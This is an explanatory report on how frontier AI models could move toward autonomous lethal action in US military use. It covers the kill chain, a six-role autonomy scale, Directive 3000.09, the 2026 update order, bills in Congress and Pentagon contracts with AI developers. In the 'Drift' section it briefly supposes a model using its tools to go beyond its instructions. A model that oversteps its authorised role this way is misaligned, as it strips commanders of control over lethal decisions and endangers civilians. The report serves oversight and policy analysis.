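# Frontier AI models in defence use and how far they could move toward autonomous lethal action

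## What does it mean for an AI model to take lethal action on its own?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, calls Claude a "foundation model", a wider term for a model that is trained on massive datasets and can then do general tasks such as composing text or altering images. Since July 2025 the companies that build frontier models have signed agreements to supply the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since 2025 also calls itself the Department of War), so how much of a military strike a model may carry out is now a practical question.

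By itself, a model only turns one piece of data into another, such as a question into an answer. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, meaning other software that it can operate by writing commands. A surrounding program gives the model a goal, carries out each command the model writes (such as searching a database or requesting a satellite image), returns the result and prompts it for the next command until the task is done. What an agent can do depends mostly on its tools. The same model that can summarise intelligence reports when connected to a database of them can start a bombardment if it is connected to the system that transmits fire orders to an artillery battery.

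Militaries want such models because targeting involves more data than their staffs can read. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in 2022, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, to do work that had taken 2,000 people in the Iraq war of 2003. Claude was not yet on the market, so this saving is evidence for this kind of software in general, not for frontier models. Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models such as Claude, and 5,000 afterwards, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, cited by GZERO Media (2026). These figures don't show how many targets were correctly identified. Every US regional command already uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and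 the Pentagon wants AI at the centre of its effort to link sensors directly to weapons.

### The kill chain

The kill chain is the sequence from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps for targets found too late to include in the regular plan. In a hypothetical case, a reconnaissance drone films a long truck under netting at the edge of a wood, which could be a mobile missile launcher or a timber lorry.

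The *find* step is the detection of the truck. The drone was over that wood because its flight followed a plan based on commanders' priorities for which kinds of target matter most. In the *fix* step, staff turn more sensors on the truck to confirm what it is and exactly where, and they estimate how long it will stay there. In the *track* step, they watch it continuously. If the drone loses the truck among the trees, staff have to fix it again and perhaps find it again.

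The *target* step can take the longest. Staff check the truck against the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the directives that limit when forces may fight). They estimate the damage to anyone and anything nearby, match a weapon to the target and get approval to engage. In the *engage* step, they confirm that the truck is hostile and send an order to the operator of the chosen weapon, who has to receive and understand it. In the *assess* step, they check whether the strike worked and whether to repeat it.

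Replacing a person with a model would have the gravest effect at the approval that ends the target step and at the order in the engage step. These two decisions can already come close together. When an armed drone finds the target itself, its crew may complete both steps without lengthy coordination, and commanders can delegate the authority to engage as far down as an aircrew. The Pentagon has since revised its targeting doctrine. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), drawing on internal documents that Bloomberg had seen, reported that the new version, approved in April 2026, opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets.

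### Six roles in one strike

A model can take part in this sequence in very different ways, which the following scale sorts into six roles. The scale is explanatory, not official. It classifies uses rather than models, because the same model can have role 1 in one headquarters and role 4 in another. The earlier truck example illustrates each role.

1. **The model summarises intelligence.** An officer asks about the wood. The model searches two days of drone reports and radio intercepts and writes a paragraph: a truck of the right length arrived at night, and a missile unit was transmitting nearby. The officer decides whether that adds up to a launcher.
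2. **The model proposes targets.** Nobody has asked about the wood. The model goes through all the incoming feeds and lists the truck as a probable launcher, with coordinates and reasons. Staff take it from there.
3. **The model ranks targets and matches them with weapons.** The truck is one of forty candidates. The model puts it third, because it may drive off within the hour, and pairs it with a rocket battery in range. An officer accepts or rejects the pairing, and people send the order.
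4. **The model issues the strike order after a person approves each target.** The officer looks at the footage and approves this truck. The model writes the order and transmits it to the battery.
5. **The model issues the order unless a person vetoes it.** The officer's screen shows the truck and a countdown of ninety seconds. If the officer presses stop, nothing happens. If the officer is busy with eleven other countdowns, the rockets go.
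6. **The model chooses and strikes within bounds set beforehand.** In the morning a commander authorised strikes on missile launchers inside a certain area, until six in the evening, at least 500 metres from any building. In the afternoon the model finds the truck, classifies it as a launcher and sends an armed drone. The first person to learn of the truck reads about it in the strike report.

Suppose the truck was actually a timber lorry. In roles 1 to 4, somebody had to approve a strike on this particular truck, and so had a chance to notice the mistake. In role 5, somebody had ninety seconds to object, and in role 6 nobody had a chance to notice. The biggest change is between roles 4 and 5, because an officer who does nothing prevents the strike in role 4 but permits it in role 5. The lower roles can still get the driver killed, because an officer may approve the strike after reading a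 summary that leaves out a report of logging in the area.

Most published examples fall in the middle of the scale. *A military chatbot can create battle plans* describes an example of role 3, an early demonstration of a chatbot called AIP. A user confirmed the presence of an enemy tank and asked for courses of action, and the chatbot offered a fighter jet, long-range artillery or infantry with shoulder-launched missiles. A commander chose the infantry, and the chatbot drew up a plan with a route to the tank. In the 2026 war with Iran, according to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon reportedly used AI to recommend hundreds of targets, locate and prioritise them, and evaluate whether striking them was legal, which covers roles 2 and 3. Maven reaches role 4 because, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe, it automatically passes target information and fire orders to artillery units once a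 person approves. This doesn't show that a language model writes those orders, since ordinary software can fill in a form.

### Where the official definitions fall

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Role 4 is therefore semi-autonomous and role 6 autonomous. Role 5 is also autonomous, because the operator can stop an engagement but has not selected the target. The directive calls this sub-category an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. It does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires senior officials to approve some of them.

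Roles 1 to 3 are decision support. A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends military decisions and leaves the decision to a person. Directive 3000.09 contains no definition of it and does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who found no single clean definition in the literature either, list six functions:

- taking in data of all kinds
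- generating information for particular users
- letting users build their own displays and reports
- automating steps that carry out a decision
- sharing a common picture with others
- connecting directly to other military systems

Sending fire orders falls under "automating steps that carry out a decision", so software can be called decision support even when it performs role 4.

Academic writers instead describe a person as "in the loop" if the system cannot strike without that person's consent, and "on the loop" if the system can strike but the person watches and can intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons (role 4) and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones (role 5).

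Whether a model is acting on its own depends largely on what counts as selecting a target. Under the directive, choosing a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, counts, but choosing a general class or type of target does not. An officer who approves "the three launchers in that wood" has therefore selected a target, but if the officer approves only "launchers of this type", a model that then strikes one is in role 6. Some cases fall in between. Just Security describes a drone swarm on its way to a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time it arrives, and the definitions do not settle whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one.

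The definition of "autonomous" also depends on what a system can do, while that of "semi-autonomous" depends on what its users intend it to do. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as weapons that can run a whole mission themselves with an operator on the loop. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on each engagement. If so, a weapon capable of role 5 works in role 4 because its makers and users have set it up that way, and they could change the setup without building a new weapon.

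It is also unclear which part of a system counts as the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that the Pentagon's definition is about a function, selecting and engaging targets, but that people still apply it to the drone or the missile. Meanwhile, orchestration software, which combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once, is coming close to selecting targets itself. If the Pentagon keeps looking only at the munition, a model in role 6 that commands ordinary drones could fall outside the directive. CSIS wants the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets, whether it runs in a munition or in the software above it. The paper also urges the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now, so its proposal is not a call for restraint. CSIS seems right about the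 wording, which would make roles 5 and 6 autonomous wherever the model runs. President Trump ordered an update of the directive on June 5, 2026, but no revised text had surfaced by early December.

### Cloud and edge

Frontier models are large and normally run in the cloud, on remote servers that users reach over a network. Edge deployment means running a model on the weapon or vehicle itself. The difference matters because networks fail in war. CSIS notes that most drones need a continuous link to an operator to fly, identify targets and fire, and jamming, terrain or distance can cut it. A drone that relies on a cloud model then loses both the model and the operator, while a drone with an onboard model loses only the operator. In role 4, a drone with an onboard model holds fire because it can't receive approval, but in role 5 it strikes because it can't receive a veto, unless its designers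 made a lost link count as one. Jamming therefore gives militaries a lasting reason to make weapons more autonomous.

Sources disagree on how far anyone has got with this. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can reportedly select and engage targets without an operator. CSIS also calls the V2U fully autonomous, but says nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy at the edge. Neither source describes a frontier model on board, and role 6 does not need one, since Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s. But the Harpy only homes in on radar emissions. A frontier model can combine a photograph, an intercept and a written report to classify a truck as a launcher, and it can do this from a distant server for a fleet of weapons that have little autonomy of their own.

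### Drift

An AI model can take lethal action "on its own" in the sense that no person picks the particular target, or in the sense that no one has authorised it to have that role. A Harpy drone acts on its own only in the first sense. No one picks the particular radar it destroys, but a government bought it for that purpose and a commander launched it. Drift leads to autonomy in the second sense. It occurs when a model's role moves toward choosing and striking targets without a decision that authorises that role. If senior officials review a launcher-hunting system in role 6 and approve it, there is no drift, even if their decision is a bad one. But a unit might have a system that is approved only for role 4. Its officers begin to approve launchers in batches of thirty, and on a busy night somebody switches on automatic approval. The system is now in role 5 or 6, and nobody with the authority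 to put it there has done so. This can happen without a malfunction and without the model having aims of its own. A model that used its tools to go beyond its instructions would also be a case of drift, but a rarer one than a changed setting.

### The parties

The main customer is the Pentagon. In January 2026 its secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The Pentagon is now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The suppliers are model developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in February 2026 after refusing to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Companies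 such as Palantir and Anduril work between the developers and the soldiers, making the military software and the weapons. The White House and Congress can change the rules for all of them. Campaigners are pressing for stricter rules. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's terms as a sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards, and looks to the governments negotiating at the United Nations in Geneva. Ukraine, Russia, Israel and China are also fielding or testing their own military AI.

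## Who has to authorise an autonomous weapon?

The American rule is in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that separates semi-autonomous weapons (role 4) from autonomous ones (roles 5 and 6). Three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before the Pentagon formally develops it, and three have to approve it again before troops use it. The directive has four exemptions and a waiver. Because it is an internal policy, a secretary of defense can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

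The Pentagon issued the first version of the directive in 2012, and the latest public version dates from January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the 2023 revision was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. The directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of weapons with autonomous functions, whether or not they are lethal. It excludes cyber operations, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions an operator steers by hand, and anything that is not a weapon system.

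### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The core requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and the omission is deliberate. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of judgment changes with the environment a weapon operates in. A ship's crew facing a dozen incoming missiles has seconds to respond, and requiring a person to approve each interception could get the crew killed. An officer deciding whether to strike the truck under its netting has time to consult a lawyer.

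This standard does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". In role 6, a commander authorises strikes on missile launchers inside one area until six in the evening. The commander has exercised judgment about the kind of target, the place and the time, but not about the individual truck that is struck. The reviewers decide for each weapon whether that is enough.

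The requirements around the phrase are more definite than the phrase. A weapon has to work in realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It has to finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it has to stop or ask an operator. Its controls have to show trained operators which actions are theirs, which the system will perform, and how to switch functions on and off. A launcher-hunting system that left its area or kept striking after six o'clock would not meet these requirements. But no requirement sets how long before a strike the last human decision may come, or how general that decision may be. It could be a judgment in the morning about a whole class of targets, or one about a single truck ten seconds before impact.

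### The senior review

The first approval comes before "formal development", which starts at Milestone B for a large programme and after the preliminary design review for others. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the second most senior American officer) must all agree. The second approval comes before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use. The same officials must agree, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists supports them, and it can advise a military service on whether a weapon needs the review.

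Engineers can do research and build early prototypes before anyone reviews the weapon. Experiments and exercises do not count as fielding, but using a prototype in war does. The directive requires both approvals for weapons that the Pentagon develops and then fields, so a finished product from a private company seems to need only the second.

Before development, the three officials have to verify that:

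- the design allows appropriate human judgment in the way the military plans to use the weapon
- the weapon will keep to the intended time, area and other limits, or else stop or ask
- the design and the plan for its use take account of risks to people and things that are not targets
- safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity make failures less likely and less harmful
- there are plans for realistic tests, including tests against enemy countermeasures
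- there are plans to keep any AI consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI
- lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review

The officials earlier accepted plans, but before fielding they look for results. Tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need training and doctrine that explain the limits of its autonomy. The legal review has to be final. The officials also have to confirm that somebody is monitoring the weapon's surroundings, data and use for changes that could contribute to failures. This monitoring matters because a weapon can pass every test in role 4 and drift into role 5 a year later.

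Frontier models fit these criteria badly. One of the ethical principles requires AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses throughout their life cycles. A general-purpose model has no such defined uses. Reviewers could instead approve one use of a model, such as classifying vehicles as launchers, and require tests of that use alone.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those in the approval. Smaller changes need only testing. Developers replace their frontier models every few months. If the Pentagon approved the launcher-hunting system with one version of a model and then installed its successor, the mission and targets would stay the same. The new version might be better on average, yet it could mistake a different set of lorries for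 launchers. The directive sets no threshold for whether that is a substantial change. Strictly applied, the rule would require several senior reviews a year for one weapon, and the three officials responsible are probably too busy to do them carefully.

### What needs no review

The US Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review, though not from its ordinary rules on testing, law and purchasing:

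- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that engage only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people)
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for instance by jamming a drone's radio

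The two defensive exemptions cover the cases where role 5 is most justified. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles unless somebody stops it has an obvious kind of target and must act immediately. The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles is looser, because it does not limit them to intercepting sudden or massed attacks. A role-5 system that hunted for launchers before they fired would need the review because it fits neither exemption, and so would a role-6 system, because it has no supervising operator.

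For frontier models, the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters most. A model that finds a truck, ranks it as a target, picks the rocket battery and writes the fire order needs no senior review as long as a person selects the truck. The exemption also covers a weapon that could strike by itself if nobody intends to use it that way. Anduril's Altius drones roughly fit this description if their operators really make each final decision.

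Outsiders cannot easily check how a weapon is intended to be used. STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 drone, says an operator fully controls its precision strikes. According to Just Security, a 2021 United Nations report described the drone being used in Libya against supply convoys and retreating forces without a data link to its operator, and some analysts suggested that it was fully autonomous. STM disputes this, and the drone's hardware does not show which account is correct.

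The directive has two safeguards for exemptions. The office that buys a weapon should record why it is exempt, once before development and once before fielding. Commanders of the regional and functional commands must also ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption without specific approval. A unit that switches on automatic approval on its own authority therefore breaks the directive. But only the unit's own chain of command is required to notice, and it may have little incentive to intervene if it likes the results.

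### The waiver and the record so far

In cases of urgent military need, the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or set a time limit. The waiver removes the requirement that officials outside the programme review and approve the weapon, but the requirements for human judgment, compliance with the law of war and a separate legal review still apply.

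Little is publicly known about how often the Pentagon has used these procedures. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, officials said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The military may not have been building autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories, or programme offices may have had good reason to describe their weapons as semi-autonomous. The public can't tell which explanation is right because the offices do not publish their reasons for claiming an exemption. The 2019 statement also predates the mass use of drones in Ukraine and any military use of frontier models. In July 2026, Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also of no direct statement from the Pentagon that it had not. Its analysis said that Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could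 eventually produce such a weapon.

The defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress each year, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, section 1061 of the fiscal year 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees which weapon a waiver covers, why it was granted and how long it lasts. This makes it harder to grant a waiver without Congress knowing, but it doesn't give the committees the power to refuse one.

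### The update of 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. Section 3(a) gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a yearly review of the directive because AI changes so quickly. According to CSIS, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision schedule.

The order contains no instruction to loosen or tighten any particular rule. The update has to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and it has to match the general policy in section 2 of the memorandum. That policy pulls in two directions. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a review by three senior officials is an easy thing to call a barrier. It also requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, where "controllable" means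 that people can monitor what a system does and correct it. (A further rule, aimed at vendors, is that no company may be able to disable or alter a model that the military depends on without the government's approval.)

Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, described the order as a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails. That fits the administration's mood, since the memorandum opens with a complaint about the "undue bureaucracy" of its predecessors, but a modest revision could also satisfy section 3(a). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it, a gap that an update could fill. This is true of AI outside weapons, but the directive already requires "rigorous" tests of AI in weapons, and further tests when the software changes.

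Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected to the speed. In a letter of June 12 from the Office of Senator Gallego (2026), he asked Hegseth for answers to six questions by June 26:

- How would the new directive prevent friendly fire, whether from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or the targeting recommendations of decision-support systems?
- Had the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries would use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access to allied territory?
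- How was it balancing rapid adoption against enemy manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths?
- What safeguards protected civilians in countries that host American forces?
- Had allies received briefings about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory, and how regularly?
- Which staff were responsible for limiting civilian harm, and did the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body for drones and autonomy, have any of its own?

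The questions about allies contain an argument that is mostly missing from the wider debate. If an enemy can trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing villagers near an American base, the host government may close the base, and the enemy does not need to destroy the weapon. This gives even a government that cares only about military power a reason to test slowly. None of the six questions is about whether the senior review would survive, although Gallego warns in the covering text against disrupting "rigorous reviews".

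By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no text of an update was public, and no report had surfaced that the Pentagon had issued one. The update may be late, or the Pentagon may have issued it without publishing it. Issuing it unpublished would be a change from 2023, when the Pentagon cleared the directive for public release and briefed reporters the same day. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters within the same 90 days, so some of the new guidance may be secret even if the update is published. The 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules, but nobody outside the government can be sure that it is still in force. This uncertainty also affects some of the Pentagon's contracts with AI developers, which cite the directive.

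### Does the directive reach software?

The directive applies to weapon systems, while a frontier model is software that usually runs on servers far from any weapon. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in their CSIS paper that software which selects targets is itself the weapon, because the directive's test concerns function rather than hardware. They expect orchestration software to meet that test soon by selecting and engaging targets with no person in the loop. They also find support in the June memorandum, which treats AI as a stack of layers and requires the AI systems themselves to be controllable.

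In the Just Security analysis, Noah Tan thinks the existing categories are basically sound and need an update, not an overhaul. But Tan finds it unclear where the directive would place the agents behind what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", meaning AI that plans, tests and carries out actions in several steps. Tan also expects that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of machines than in any single one. The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, since both want the policy to address software. CSIS wants a new definition that names it, while Tan wants the Pentagon to explain how the present definitions apply to it.

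Suppose an orchestration program built around a frontier model commands twenty ordinary drones, which can fly to a point and dive on it but cannot choose anything. A commander sets limits in the morning, and in the afternoon the program finds the truck and sends a drone to it. An office that looked only at the drone would treat it like any other remotely operated munition. If the office looked only at the program, it would see no explosives and conclude that the directive did not apply because the program was not a weapon system. The drone and the program would both escape the review, although together they perform role 6.

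The directive's wording makes that outcome hard to defend. Its glossary defines an operator as a person, and no person selected the truck, so the drone was not working as a semi-autonomous weapon when it struck. The directive refers to the Pentagon's dictionary for the term "weapon system", which the dictionary has long defined as one or more weapons with all the related equipment, people and services they need to function. Software that supplies the drones' only targets easily fits that definition. The directive also lists functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may automate, including cueing targets to operators, prioritising targets and timing the shot. Orchestration software routinely does all three. Finally, the directive requires a senior review when someone modifies a non-autonomous weapon to make it autonomous. On the law, Tan therefore seems right that the present text can cover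 the case.

In practice, somebody has to submit the system for review. The office that buys the drones must record why they are exempt, and can do so truthfully. The office that buys the program is buying information technology and may never ask whether it needs an exemption. Months later, a third group may connect the program to the drones by changing a configuration file in a headquarters. A sentence in the directive stating that software can be an autonomous weapon system would give the software office a duty it can't overlook. This is a good reason to adopt the CSIS amendment, even if it only clarifies what the text already implies.

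The amendment would change less for Maven. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, made Maven a formal programme of record and in effect the backbone of the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and weapons across the services, according to CSIS. As long as a person approves each target before Maven sends the fire order, it stays in role 4 and needs no senior review under either proposal. If that approval step were a setting an administrator could turn off, the software would be capable of selecting and engaging targets by itself, and the CSIS definition, which is based on capability, would arguably cover it. But the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what their owners intend, and CSIS does not propose to change it, so the setting could go unreviewed for years.

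CSIS also offers a much wider definition, under which the directive would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, even one that only summarises drone reports. If the three officials had to review every model in roles 1 to 3, they would either stop the models from being adopted or sign whatever reached them, and the second seems more likely. The narrower definition is better. Gallego is right that bad recommendations can cause friendly fire, but decision-support systems need their own rules, for example on testing and on what an officer has to see before approving a target.

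Tan's other proposal may matter more than the dispute over software. A weapon is semi-autonomous if a person has selected a "specific target group", and Tan wants the Pentagon to state how tightly such a group must be bounded. Under the current directive, a general class of targets or a particular model of vehicle does not qualify. If an update accepted "all launchers in this area until six" as a specific group, the commander would count as having selected the truck that morning without having heard of it. The orchestration program would then move from role 6 to role 4 and out of the senior review, with no change to its code or to the definition of an autonomous weapon.

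### Bills in Congress

Congress could put the directive's rules into law, where a secretary could not rewrite them. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed this in its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027, finished on June 10. Arms Control Today reports that the committee's text would turn the existing review process into law and add detail to the standard of human judgment. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to give them enough data to monitor it, and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to track failures and near misses in a central repository. Nobody could use AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

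For frontier models, the most useful demand is for records of target selection. After a strike on a timber lorry, investigators would want to know which reports the model had read and how it had ranked them, and the drone's logs would not contain this information. The demand for manual control is harder to apply, because an operator cannot take control of a drone when jamming has cut the link to it.

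The committee's text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. It closely follows a proposal by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the Republican majority accepted it into the bill. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, the Senate bill would apply its rules on testing and human oversight before prototyping, earlier than the directive's first review. It would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems and make its commander the main authority for testing them in operational conditions. The people responsible for getting drones into service would then also judge whether the drones work. The committee gave the Pentagon's office for operational testing an independent role, but the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

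The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command without waiting for Congress to create it. Vincent reports that, under a memo on the plan, officials are to send Trump their choice of commander by January 7, 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the secretary can delegate the authorities he already has, according to the memo.

The House committee's June 5 version told the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but left the content largely to the Pentagon. In the Senate, Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, with design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well as launch decisions, but the committee left that out. Another Senate bill, S. 4656, copies the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon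 and extends to contracts for training, hosting or supplying AI. It therefore reaches the software through the supplier, an approach neither CSIS nor Tan suggested.

The House Armed Services Committee released the final defence bill on December 8, 2026 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The bill is worth $1.15 trillion (Carter, 2026, *What’s in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*). It is not yet established whether the Senate committee's framework survived the negotiations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has no section under the framework's heading in its titles on procurement and on research and testing, but the framework could equally be in a later title. Those two titles include standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones, and requirements for the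 autonomy of uncrewed ships. Both provisions concern putting autonomy into service, and the directive largely exempts defence against small drones from senior review.

### The talks at the United Nations

No treaty requires anyone to approve an autonomous weapon, beyond what the law of war requires for all weapons. In 2013, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed to start discussing autonomous weapons, and a group of government experts has met on the subject for years. In 2023, the United Nations set a goal of a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security attributes the failure to meet that goal partly to disagreement over how to define such weapons.

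The experts were still discussing a draft text, including its definitions, in 2025. The United States and Russia have resisted a binding agreement. Any common definition would have to specify whether it covers software that commands ordinary drones. The American definition is also under revision.

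## What do the Pentagon's contracts with AI developers allow?

Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon but gives AI developers no say over how their models are used, so any say they have comes from their contracts. Since January 2026 the Pentagon has wanted those contracts to allow every lawful use of a model. Little of their text is public, but the most revealing passage so far is the weapons clause in OpenAI's February 2026 agreement, which forbids much less than OpenAI's summary suggests.

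### The prototype contracts of 2025

The first four contracts date from the summer of 2025. DefenseScoop reported in June that OpenAI had won one to build prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains" ("enterprise" means administration and office work). By July, Anthropic, Google and xAI (the maker of the Grok models) had similar contracts. Each has a ceiling of $200 million, but the ceiling does not indicate actual spending. HigherGov, a database of federal awards, lists OpenAI's contract at a potential $1,999,999, about a hundredth of the ceiling. The contract's possible end date has moved from June 2026 to June 2027.

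The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The four companies agreed to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended applications range from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". All four contracts also provide for refining the models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

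Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that these terms cast doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later announced, since both had already signed contracts that mention autonomous systems. The doubt is reasonable, but the phrase is weak evidence because it also covers unarmed boats that steer themselves. A list of what each company had to deliver would be better evidence, but the government blacked out the descriptions of items the Pentagon added as the project grew, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

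The contracts cover much more than software. The Pentagon may give the developers test data based on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the developers comment on those plans, report how well their models perform and predict what future models will be able to do. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy staff from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, games that simulate real situations.

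The developers also have to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, calls this a conflict of interest and wants independent assessors to make the forecasts. It makes sense for the Pentagon to ask developers, because they know things about their next models that no outsider can know. But officials in a hurry may treat the forecasts as a substitute for their own tests.

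The government had released only one of the later agreements for classified networks, OpenAI's, dated February 27, 2026. Under one new clause, OpenAI's engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including the regional commands that run American wars. The agreement also has a "System Oversight" section, but the government blacked out all of its text. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section. But The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, so outsiders can't yet tell whether OpenAI got more oversight than the others.

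### "Any lawful use"

The Pentagon changed its terms on January 9, 2026, when Hegseth signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026). The strategy requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is a developer's published rules for how its models may be used. Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. According to a law-firm note on LexBlog, written soon after the order, the Pentagon had not published the wording.

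Under such a lawful-use clause, the law replaces the developer's rules as the limit on what the military may do. The law sets many limits on surveillance of Americans but few on autonomous weapons, because no American statute bans them and Directive 3000.09 allows them after a senior review. The Pentagon could therefore build a model into a launcher-hunting system in role 6 without breaking the contract, as long as the senior officials approved it.

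A lawful-use clause on its own may not hold the Pentagon to the directive, because the directive is internal policy. A developer that objected to an unreviewed weapon would have to argue that breaking internal policy makes a use unlawful, which is far from certain. But the clause only gives permission. It does not by itself oblige a developer to train a model that complies with every request, although an official could read the demand for models "free from usage policy constraints" that way.

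The rest of the strategy is about speed. It treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend). It calls for troops to get new models within 30 days of public release. Agent Network, one of seven flagship projects, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

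The strategy also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and it lists testing and certification among the possible barriers. The directive's senior review is not set by statute. However, the strategy does not mention the directive, which has its own waiver procedure, so it's unclear whether the board could waive the review. The under secretary for research and engineering, who sets up the board, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

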